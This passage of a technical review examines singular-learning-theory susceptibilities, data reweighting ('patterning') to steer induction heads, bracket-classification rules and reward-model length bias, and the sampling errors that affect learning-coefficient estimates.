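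They also tested whether the clusters stay together in larger models. They rebuilt the graph from the susceptibilities of five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the conductance of the same 510 sets. It was significantly below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets. This shows that the groups are not an accident of the smallest model, though random sets are a weak baseline and all the models learned from the same text with the same tokenizer. When the researchers searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that larger models respond to more modes, which blurs the groups.

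The most informative control replaced the localized posterior with random noise around the checkpoint, by setting nβ to 0 and keeping the pull of γ = 300. This still gave 288 clusters, but they were smaller, with an average of 567 sequences, and their target tokens were less varied. Unlike the posterior version, the noise version also failed to separate opening from closing quotation marks.

So random noise is enough to find many groups of similar tokens, but the finer distinctions depend on the loss. With nβ = 3 in the main experiment, the posterior's spread in a weight direction differs much from the noise's only if the loss's curvature in that direction is comparable to γ/nβ = 100 or higher. The distinctions that noise misses must therefore come largely from high-curvature directions, where small weight changes damage the predictions.

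### Networks trained on physical data

In language, researchers have to infer the patterns in the data, but in physical systems they often know them in advance. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used this to test single susceptibilities, without a response matrix or clusters. Instead of mixing in another dataset, they changed a physical quantity. If ψ(x) is a property of a state x, such as the total force of its collisions, they weight each state by e^(hψ(x)), so that a small positive h makes states with a high ψ slightly more common. For an observable f, the covariance identity then gives

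χ = −Cov_w[ f(w), Cov_x( ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ) ]

up to a small correction. The inner covariance, over the data, shows whether states with high ψ have high losses at the weights w, and the outer one, over the posterior, shows how this varies together with f.

In one experiment, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites that percolate, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The control parameter was h, the probability of occupying each site before discarding grids that don't percolate. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.6 in the training data, and the observable was the loss at the same value of h. The ordinary susceptibility was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of this range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming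 calibrated over the whole range, which has little to do with percolation itself.

They then counted only the losses at critical sites, which must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the sites the model has already seen. This version was positive everywhere and largest at small h. They took this to mean that grids with low h are better for learning percolation, and tested the prediction by retraining. Models trained on data weighted towards low h learned to produce tall connected clusters sooner, and those trained on data weighted towards high h learned to do so later. The sizes of the loss and its gradient did not predict this as cleanly. Comparing the gradient at each h with the gradient at critical sites showed a partly similar pattern, so this simpler method might have given some of the same guidance.

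In the other experiment, a transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. The observable was the loss when only the attention heads could vary, because the heads carry information between particles. Its susceptibility to collision force was positive early in training, so more collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative at about the time the error on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network's loss stayed flat, so the result depended on choosing the right component.

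Both experiments link a susceptibility to something the researchers could measure separately, and the percolation result is a successful prediction about retraining. But the researchers chose the critical sites and the collision force because they already knew what the networks had to learn. The results therefore support using susceptibilities to test a specific guess, and don't show that patterns read from a large response matrix are equally reliable. Hitchcock and colleagues also did not systematically study how their results depend on the sampler settings, which they chose using checks that did not involve the susceptibility.

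## Tests by changing the training data

Grouping similar tokens together is a weak test of a response matrix, because a matrix could pass it and still be wrong about what happens when a model trains on more of those tokens. A susceptibility predicts how a model responds to changed data, so a stronger test is to change the data, train again and examine the new model with a different measurement. The percolation experiment did this for a single susceptibility. If a whole response matrix describes how the data shape a model, a researcher should also be able to use it in reverse, to calculate which data to reweight for a desired change in the model. Wang and Murfet (2026) named this procedure in *Patterning* and tried it on two kinds of small transformer.

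### From a target to a set of weights

The researcher first chooses the observables to change, such as the excess losses of several attention heads, and estimates their susceptibilities to every item in the training data. Write these as a matrix X with one row per observable and one column per item. In the training loss, item j then gets the weight ρ_j = 1 + α · s_j. Here α sets the strength of the intervention, and the numbers s_j add up to zero so that the total weight stays the same. By the covariance identity, the posterior averages of the observables change, to first order, by

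αβ · X s

where β is the inverse temperature nβ divided by the number of items n.

If t lists the desired change in each observable, the task is to find an s for which X s = t. There are usually far more items than observables, so many solutions exist. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse X† gives the solution s = X†t, which has the smallest sum of squares and so changes the data as little as possible. The last step is to train a new model on the reweighted data and check whether the observables changed as intended.

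Suppose there are three items and two observables, and the aim is to raise the first observable by 1 and lower the second by 1.

| Item | Response of the first observable | Response of the second observable | s | Weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

Giving item A more weight would raise both observables equally without separating them, so its weight stays the same. Item B gets more weight because it lowers the second observable, and item C gets less because it lowers the first.

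The calculation becomes fragile when the observables respond alike. For two heads whose susceptibilities have a correlation of 0.98, as in the earlier example, moving them apart takes weights about ten times as large as moving them together by the same amount. Errors in the matrix also grow because, as Elliott and Murfet point out, the pseudo-inverse divides by each singular value, the strength with which a pattern of items moves a pattern of observables. If the true strength is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the inverse is 20 instead of 10. They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ) for a small constant κ. With κ = 0.01, the estimate gives 4 and the true strength gives 5, so the error matters less, but the weights are then too small to reach the full target.

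### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

In the two-layer transformer, the second principal component of the response matrix links the induction circuit with repeated phrases in the text. If the target is exactly this pattern of heads, the pseudo-inverse gives each token a weight proportional to its score on the component. Wang and Murfet took enough text for about 4,000 training steps, measured each head's susceptibility for every token, and computed each token's score. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase had strongly negative scores.

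They then trained new models of the same architecture, multiplying the loss on each token by a weight. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, tokens with scores below −2 got a weight a, and the weight changed linearly in between. With a = 4, for example, a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained four models for each of a = 0, 1, 2 and 4, for up to about 20,000 steps of repeated passes through the same text. The models with a = 1 are the control.

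Wang and Murfet used scores based on attention alone to see when the circuit formed. The main score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. With a = 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a = 2 and a = 4, they formed earlier than in the control and reached higher scores. The control models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a = 4 often had three.

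The prediction about direction was therefore right, on a measurement that does not involve susceptibilities. However, the effect was not confined to the circuit: with a = 0, the susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed. In a comparison of one model from each group, the control had the lowest loss on the original text, so strengthening the induction heads also made predictions on that text worse.

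Elliott and Murfet note that the theory gave only the direction of the intervention, and that the size of the weights was chosen separately. The intervention also followed only part of that direction. The component contrasts repeated phrases with word endings, but the weights changed only the tokens on its negative side, where the repeated phrases are.

The method found the relevant tokens without a definition of induction, which is a point in its favor. But anyone who knows what induction heads do could guess that a model trained without repeated phrases won't develop them. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with a rule that reweights repeated pairs of tokens. Such a rule would need almost no compute, while the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model.

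The researchers changed another structure, the spacing fin, without using susceptibilities to choose the edit. They looked at the map of tokens and replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space. After retraining, the tokens that had formed the fin were smeared out. In a second edit, they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 of them, and the new model's map had a second fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. These results show that the maps change with the training data and that a person can sometimes design an intervention from the map without inverting any matrix.

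### Choosing between two bracket rules

The induction experiment made one circuit stronger or weaker. In a harder test, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two solutions a model learned when both fit the training data equally well. They used a task from Li and colleagues, in which a transformer classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as correctly nested or not. Half of the 200,000 training strings are correctly nested, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the data contain no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are badly nested.

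A model can therefore learn either of two rules. The Nested rule accepts only correctly nested strings, and the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules agree on every training example and disagree only on the strings left out, so a model's accuracy on those strings shows which rule it learned. That accuracy is near 1 for Nested and near 0 for Equal-Count.

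Both rules can reach zero training loss, so a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower learning coefficient. The plan was to shift this preference by changing the coefficients, assuming that gradient descent has the same bias.

The observables were the excess losses near a Nested solution and near an Equal-Count solution, so the susceptibility matrix has two rows. Let χ_N and χ_E be a string's susceptibilities in these rows. To favor Nested, the target change lowers the first observable and raises the second. If the two rows have the same norm, the pseudo-inverse changes each string's weight in proportion to the gap χ_E − χ_N. Strings with a large positive gap should push training towards Nested, and strings with a large negative gap should push it towards Equal-Count.

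Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 models from the earlier work. They compared the three models with the highest accuracy on the left-out strings, about 0.91, with the three that had the lowest, at most 0.11. The strings with the most negative gap between the two groups were mostly correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The strings with the most positive gap were correctly nested but had no pattern the researchers could describe, so they used unbalanced strings with a nearly as extreme gap instead. These have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and the closing brackets tend to outnumber the opening ones as one reads along the string.

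The researchers generated many more strings of each type, "almost nested" and "almost equal", and replaced randomly chosen unbalanced strings with them instead of applying the calculated weights. One dataset received two copies of each of 18,300 almost nested strings, and the other received four copies of each of 19,000 almost equal strings. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them doesn't reveal which rule is right. The researchers then trained 100 models on each new dataset and 100 on the original.

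| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | Towards Nested | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction. With the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The shift with the almost equal strings was smaller. Wang and Murfet's explanation is that almost equal strings are already more common in random data, so adding more of them changes less.

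The learning coefficients fit the explanation less well. Wang and Murfet estimated them for 15 of the earlier models on all three datasets. On the data with almost nested strings, the coefficient rose in models with the Nested rule and barely changed in models with Equal-Count, as planned. The almost equal strings should have raised it in the Equal-Count models, but it fell in all the models, and most in the Nested ones. The difference between the two rules still moved in favor of Nested, which fits the theory that low coefficients are preferred, but the susceptibilities did not predict how this would happen.

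Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility leaves out the direct effect of the changed loss on the learning coefficient, so the two can move in opposite directions, as in the earlier one-weight example. Researchers could check this by estimating the missing term from the same samples.

The only control was the original dataset. Wang and Murfet did not try near misses chosen without susceptibilities, such as correctly nested strings with one bracket reversed, so it is hard to say how much of the success depended on using them. The difficulty of the strings alone can't explain both results, because the two kinds pushed the models in opposite directions.

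### Reducing style bias in a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, an openly released language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it as a reward model, which gives a score r to a response, so that developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, by minimizing

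−log( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻))) )

where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ the score of the rejected one. In open datasets of this kind, the preferred response is the longer one 56 to 63 percent of the time, and reward models amplify this into a strong correlation between length and score.

The RM-Bench benchmark measures this bias. It has 1,327 prompts, with good and bad responses in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. The good response has the richer style on the Easy split, and the bad one does on the Hard split. The styles match on the Normal split. A model that relies on style will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

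Wang and colleagues used the losses on the three splits as observables and 74,508 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset as items. They set the target to (2, −1, −2), to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses. They wanted a higher Easy loss because part of the model's success on Easy comes from the bias. They calculated one weight per pair and retrained from the same starting model. For the 5.3 percent of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses and made the weight positive. This is only roughly equivalent to using the negative weight. If the model scores the preferred response higher by 2, the swapped pair pushes the model about seven times as hard as the negative weight would.

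Each condition has five models, trained with different random seeds. The unmodified 9B model scored 87.6 percent on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with standard errors between 0.2 and 2.3. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Model | Observables | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
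| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | −9.3 | −2.0 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | −3.9 | −2.1 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

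With three observables, the 9B model's accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, and the gain on Hard and the loss on Easy almost canceled. The model became less dependent on style but no better at judging content, since its accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly.

The reweighting moved the behavior in the intended direction in a model about 3,000 times larger than the two-layer transformer. The theory does not explain the size of the effect. At the strength that Wang and colleagues used, the first-order formula predicts that the Hard loss would fall by about 2 nats, which is impossible unless it starts above 2. They acknowledge that the method operates outside the range where a linear approximation is guaranteed to hold, and that its success there is an empirical finding. The benchmarks were also not fully independent, because RM-Bench was used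 both for the observables and to measure the result, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the target.

The observables here are benchmark losses, so no row of the matrix corresponds to an attention head or other component. The experiment therefore tests whether posterior covariances can predict how data affect behavior, but it can't show which part of Gemma produces the bias or whether the retrained model computes its scores differently. Of these experiments, only the one on induction targeted particular components and then measured them.

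### A side effect and its source

The average does not show one large failure. RM-Bench includes prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer rather than refuse. With three observables, accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent.

Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. A good answer to such a prompt is usually much longer than a refusal, so an intervention against length could easily do harm here. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 percent had negative weights, which taught the retrained model to prefer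 the refusal. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounts for only about 60 percent of the reduction.

They then repeated the retraining with the weights of these 2,112 pairs set to 1. The accuracy drop on the harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the gain on Hard was 14.6 points and the drop on RewardBench 2 did not change. This is probably the most convincing result in the study, because changing only the small set of examples the researchers had identified as the cause recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

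The fifteen observables in the table are a more systematic remedy. They separate the three splits for each of five categories: chat, code, mathematics, harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. With a target for each category, the drop on the Easy version of the harmless prompts was only 1.7 points. But the drop on RewardBench 2 was about three times as large, and 18 percent of the pairs had negative weights.

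The finer target also shows that the size of the response only loosely follows the size of the requested change. The target for code was twice the target for mathematics, but accuracy on Hard rose by 2.1 points for code (standard error 2.2) and by 22.7 points for mathematics.

Wang and colleagues also checked the weights against OffsetBias, a part of the Skywork data designed to counter style bias. Its pairs had above-average weights under the finer target. In every category except code, their average susceptibility was positive for the Easy loss and negative for the Hard loss, as expected if the data reduce the bias.

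### Other models and other methods

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the 9B model for the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different developer, without calculating new susceptibilities. With three observables, the gains on Hard were as large in the other Gemma models as in the original, but only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, in Llama. The weights therefore capture something that the Gemma models share. What they share may partly reflect the data, but not entirely, because the data were the same for Llama. Reusing the weights saves computation, because calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

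The closest competing method is SteerRM, from Sun and colleagues, which needs no training. It finds the features for formatting in a sparse autoencoder and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM's best result in its main configuration was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard and a loss of 5.5 on Easy, with overall accuracy up by 1.6. This is almost identical to the result with fifteen observables. When SteerRM's developers chose the features with samples from RM-Bench, the gain on Hard reached 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 with three observables. These comparisons involve different reward models, since nobody has run SteerRM on Gemma 2 9B.

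On reward models built from Gemma 2 2B, the transferred weights with three observables gained 16.0 points on Hard but lost 17.7 on Easy, while SteerRM gained 5.7 on Hard and lost only 4.3 on Easy. On Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM gained 9.2 points on Hard, far more than the transferred weights did. Patterning is thus competitive with SteerRM on Hard within the Gemma family, but it takes much more compute. Better data can achieve far more than either method. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with 40 million preference pairs scores 97.6 percent on Easy and 93.5 percent on Hard.

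The patterning weights tended to be lower for pairs in which the preferred response was longer, with a correlation of −0.23 between the weight and the difference in word count. Formatting added almost nothing once the lengths matched. A simpler rule based on length alone might therefore do as well, and Wang and colleagues tested one on the same data in a single run. They gave lower weights to pairs with a longer preferred response and higher weights to pairs with a longer rejected one. Accuracy rose by 30.0 points on Hard but fell by 41.3 on Easy, and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4. In the same comparison, patterning changed these scores by +12.2, −13.6 and −1.5.

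This shows that patterning does more than penalize length, but not that it beats a well-chosen length rule. The length rule tested was about 4.4 times as steep as a linear rule with the same spread of weights as patterning. It gave a weight of −1.5 to a pair whose difference in length was one standard deviation above average, and 3.4 to a pair one standard deviation below. Wang and colleagues tuned the patterning target in a sweep, but they acknowledge that they did not tune the length rule and that a gentler version might strike a better balance.

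The study also does not compare its weights with those from classical influence functions or plain gradient similarity, either of which could fill the same matrix. Both did better than posterior covariances in the language-model test by Kreer and colleagues, though the differences were within the noise. Running the same pipeline with a gradient-based matrix would show whether sampling the posterior is worth the computation.

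## Sources of error in the estimates

The theory defines a learning coefficient at a minimum of the average loss over all possible data, and a susceptibility under an exact posterior around that minimum. In practice, researchers substitute the weights at which training stopped, a finite sample of text and a short run of a noisy sampler. Each substitution introduces an error, and the errors affect learning coefficients and susceptibilities differently.

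### A checkpoint on a slope

Trained weights are only approximately a minimum, as Elliott and Murfet point out. If the loss still slopes at the checkpoint, the sampler drifts downhill and the estimate falls, as in the earlier example of a negative estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the extreme case, a loss that is exactly linear near the checkpoint with gradient g. The estimate is then

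λ̂ = −τ²‖g‖²/γ

where τ is the inverse temperature nβ. If the loss also has curvature μ, the same calculation gives, for one direction,

λ̂ = τμ / (2(τμ + γ)) − τ²g²(τμ + 2γ) / (2(τμ + γ)²)

The first term is the quadratic formula from earlier, and the second is a penalty for the slope g. With τ = 30, γ = 300 and μ = 1, the first term is 0.045 and the second is 2.6g². Baker and colleagues used these values of τ and γ for the two-layer transformer. A slope of 0.13 cancels the direction's whole contribution, and a steeper slope makes the contribution negative.

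Estimates on a chosen kind of text are more prone to this error than estimates on the full mixture. At a minimum of the full loss, the slopes on different kinds of text cancel on average, but the slope on any one kind can be nonzero. If code makes up 1 percent of the text, the slope on code can be 99 times as steep as the slope on everything else, in the opposite direction, and the two still cancel. The error grows with the square of the slope, so estimates on rare kinds of text are the most at risk. A clearly negative estimate reveals the problem, but a moderate slope only makes a head look simpler on the chosen text than it is, which is harder to notice.

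A covariance does not depend on the reference loss L(w*), because subtracting a constant from either quantity leaves it unchanged. A slope in the loss at w* still affects the covariance, since the samples settle downhill from w* and the covariance describes the loss there. Component susceptibilities do depend on the reference loss, because their formula combines averages from two sets of samples. If L(w*) is too high by c, for example because the researcher measured it on a different batch of text, each token's susceptibility shifts by c times the gap between the token's average relative loss in the two sets.

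### A sample in place of the population

The parameters that minimize the loss on a sample differ from those that minimize the true average loss, which biases an estimate made at the true minimum. For each direction of a regular model that can match the true distribution, this estimate averages ½ − β/2 instead of ½, where β is the inverse temperature per sample. With Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n and n = 500 samples, the average is 0.42. With τ = nβ = 30 and 100,000 samples, the error is below 0.0002. The bias matters mostly for restricted datasets with only a few hundred examples.

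Elliott and Murfet distinguish two meanings of a covariance. First, on a fixed sample, it is exactly the rate at which the sample's posterior average changes when one example gets more weight, whatever the model or the amount of data. Second, a companion paper proves that the same covariance approaches the population susceptibility as τ grows and β shrinks. The language-model experiments described earlier use a tiny β but keep τ between 3 and 30, so the theorem gives limited support for interpreting their covariances as population susceptibilities, and the first meaning is safer.

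The probability factor that Baker and colleagues leave out of the formula for a component's susceptibility differs between attention heads, so the raw sizes of two heads' susceptibilities are not comparable. Dividing each head's column of susceptibilities by its standard deviation removes the factor exactly, but also removes any real difference in how strongly the heads respond.

### Step size, run length and pull

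No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the localized posterior of a neural network correctly. The existing proofs require the gradient to grow at most in proportion to the distance from some point. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks, whose loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights for N layers. Older results imply that samplers of this type can diverge on such losses. In practice they often give good local estimates, and the paper calls explaining why an open theoretical problem.

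The effect of the step size is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. Suppose each step moves the weights by η times τ times the gradient, plus noise. Without a pull, a direction with curvature μ contributes 1/(2 − ητμ) to the estimate instead of ½. If ητμ is 0.1, the contribution is 0.526, which agrees with Cai's exact value for this case. If ητμ is 1, the contribution doubles to 1, and at 2 the sampler diverges. The variance of the loss grows by the square of the factor by which the contribution grows, so covariances of the excess loss have larger relative errors than coefficients do.

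Smaller steps cause the opposite error, because the sampler starts at the checkpoint and needs time to spread out. Suppose τ = 30, γ = 300, and the steepest curvature is 5,000, which Wang and colleagues measured at one point in training the two-layer transformer. The step size η must then stay below about 0.000013. At that size, the sampler's position along a flat direction depends on its starting point for about 250 steps, so 200 consecutive draws would contain roughly one independent sample of that direction.

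The pull γ has no correct value either. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with k directions per factor of ten, the quadratic formula predicts that the estimate falls by k/2 each time γ rises tenfold, without leveling off, as long as γ/τ stays within the range of the curvatures. A covariance can be even more sensitive to γ. If two losses both slope along a flat direction, where only the pull limits the samples, halving γ doubles that direction's contribution to their covariance. A weak pull can also let samples leave the region where the model's predictions stay the same.

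Published settings differ widely, including among studies of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but predicts unseen ones only much later. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) both use networks that learn addition modulo 53 from 40 percent of the possible pairs, and both set γ to 5. The first uses τ = 2, picked in a search over 25 combinations of settings, and the second uses τ = 30. On the same network, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.14 to the estimate at the first setting and 0.43 at the second. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) varies γ between 1 and 5 and the number of steps between 400 and 2,000 across experiments to keep the sampler numerically stable.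 Cullen and colleagues are more careful, holding the settings fixed across all runs and interpreting their estimates only up to an unknown scale.

### Networks with known answers

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of the sampler. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient of any optimal weights, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of a randomly generated solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed solutions whose exact coefficients they could compute. They used the most degenerate solutions possible in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They tested more typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation for these is too slow in larger networks.

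One study compared five samplers over 100 problems of each kind, running each sampler for 50,000 steps and using only the last tenth. Every sampler's average error was close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and a variant modeled on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. RMSProp preconditioning divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size.

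The errors also depended on the kind of solution. SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps mostly led to more failed runs. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. In the small networks where they could test both kinds of solution, two samplers that use momentum did best overall.

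They then estimated the coefficients of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer during training. The RMSProp curves were consistent, unlike the SGLD curves. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned error values, whereas SGLD could return "plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign". Nobody knows the true coefficients of these heads, so the judgment that the SGLD values were inaccurate rests on their inconsistency. RMSProp's visible errors are still a good reason to prefer it.

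The benchmark is less informative about the settings used for language models. It has τ of about 72,000 and γ = 1, so a direction reaches half its true contribution at a curvature of about 0.000014. With the language-model settings of τ = 30 and γ = 300, this happens only at a curvature of 10. The benchmark therefore tests whether a sampler can recover the true coefficient at a much finer resolution than the language-model estimates use. Deep linear networks are also only mildly singular. Their coefficient is always half the number of directions that leave the set of optimal weights, so none of them behaves like the loss u⁴, whose coefficient is 1/4.

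Estimates can also be checked against a formula that Cullen and colleagues derive for two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit and learn addition modulo p. For a network with K hidden units that has learned the general rule, the predicted coefficient is ½K(3p − 1). Their estimates grew linearly with both p and K, as predicted. But the network has 3pK weights, and half that number is within 1 percent of the prediction at p = 53, so an estimator that merely counted weights would also show this linear growth.

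### Noise in the measured loss

Researchers usually measure the loss at each sampled set of weights on a small batch of data, so the recorded value varies from batch to batch even when the weights are the same. This noise mostly cancels in the average loss, but it matters for an alternative estimator by Toru Imai that doesn't need the reference loss. That estimator is τ² times the variance of the loss, which also equals λ for large τ under suitable conditions. The batch noise adds to the variance, and multiplying by τ² magnifies the error.

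Cai's correction measures the loss on several independent batches at every sampled set of weights. The estimator uses the spread among these measurements to estimate how much of the variance is noise, then subtracts that amount. Cai proves that, for a given path of samples, the result equals on average the variance that noiseless measurements would give. The proof requires these batches to be independent of those the sampler uses to update the weights. The correction doesn't remove errors in the path itself.

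Cai first tested the estimator on the losses u² and u²v² at τ = 10,000, adding artificial noise to each measurement. Both losses have λ = ½. The uncorrected variance gave 6.8 and 6.7, and the noise, which adds 6.25, caused almost all the excess. The corrected estimates were 0.58 and 0.43. Exact sampling at this temperature would give about 0.42 for u²v², so its shortfall from ½ comes from the temperature and not from the correction.

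The other test used five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The table gives averages over the five networks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Quantity | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.793 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| Average loss, relative to the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, relative to the lowest loss on the path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
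| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual estimate, in the second row, is negative until about epoch 8, when the networks are still far from a minimum. The corrected variance reaches a low point between epochs 37 and 49 and then rises in all five networks, while the uncorrected variance keeps falling. At epoch 40, noise accounts for 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance. The early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength. However, the late rise disappeared when Cai removed the variation explained by a linear fit, so it may reflect slopes rather than complexity. In Cai's linear case, the slope adds exactly as much to the variance as it subtracts from the usual estimate. A large disagreement between the variance and the usual estimate therefore suggests that the checkpoint is not a minimum.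 Cai describes the MNIST result as specific to one kind of network, and wider tests remain to be done.

### Whether the order can be trusted

Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are accurate in size, but they expect them to rank two heads correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland also argue that in many uses changes in the estimates matter more than their values, and they measured how often each sampler ordered two solutions correctly. The RMSProp and Adam versions again did best in the larger networks. They ordered solutions correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values, which supports the claim that order is easier to estimate than size.

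But the pairs in this test were easy to tell apart. In the class with about 10 million weights, the networks had 2 to 20 layers and widths of 500 to 2,000, so many of the true coefficients must have differed by a large factor. Two heads of equal size in one network, however, may differ by only a few percent. The benchmark also works at such fine resolution that the reversals described earlier, in which a few steep directions outweigh many shallow ones, rarely occur.

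In Cai's table, two of the four estimates are higher at epoch 100 than at epoch 40 and two are lower, so a ranking can depend on the method even when it compares stages of one network's training. A ranking is believable when the gap is large, the text and settings are the same, and the ranking holds over a range of temperatures and pull strengths. Much of the argument about specialized heads depends on comparisons between kinds of text, which are the least reliable because both the slopes and the curvatures change with the data.

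### Noise in a covariance

A covariance estimated from a limited number of draws is almost never zero, even when the true covariance is. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, whose error is easier to state. With 200 independent draws and a true correlation of zero, the estimated correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.07. SGLD draws are not independent, because each starts where the last one ended. If both quantities keep, on average, 90 percent of their deviation from the mean from one draw to the next, 200 draws carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.22.

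A response matrix contains thousands of these estimates. If none of 20,000 tokens had any connection with a head and their losses fluctuated independently, nearly 1,000 tokens would still show correlations beyond ±0.14 with 200 independent draws, and the most extreme would be near 0.28. With 20 draws, the most extreme would exceed 0.7. A researcher who looks for a pattern among the most extreme tokens is therefore looking partly at noise.

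How much sampling noise matters depends on how much the true correlations vary between tokens. If their standard deviation is 0.1, per-token estimates from two separate sampling runs would correlate at about 0.67 with 200 independent draws per run, but only at about 0.16 with 20.

Averaging over many tokens reduces the error less than averaging independent measurements would, because all the per-token values come from the same draws. The average over 20,000 tokens of code, for example, is a single covariance estimated from 200 draws. Tokens whose losses rise and fall together also receive nearly the same error, so noise can produce groups of tokens with similar values. In the component formula, an error in the separate run that samples the full posterior looks like a response shared by all the heads.

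### What to look for in a published result

A few checks would catch most of these errors, and most of them cost little compared with the sampling itself.

- Researchers should repeat the sampling with new random seeds and report how well the results agree, token by token for a response matrix. Training new networks from different starting weights is a separate check, which shows whether a finding is particular to one network.
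- A sweep over the inverse temperature, the pull and the step size shows whether a comparison depends on them. A single setting chosen because the sampler was stable there does not.
- The loss along the sampler's path should rise from the checkpoint's value and level off. Spikes suggest that the steps are too large, and a loss that is still rising at the end means that the run was too short. If the loss falls below its starting value, the checkpoint is not a minimum.
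- For a data-restricted coefficient, the same calculation on random subsets of the full data, of the same size as the chosen one, shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
- A baseline that uses only curvature shows what the sampling adds. Cullen and colleagues tracked the trace of the Hessian alongside the coefficient, averaging over 100 training runs. The two moved together until the networks had learned the general rule. After that, the coefficient kept falling while the trace rose.

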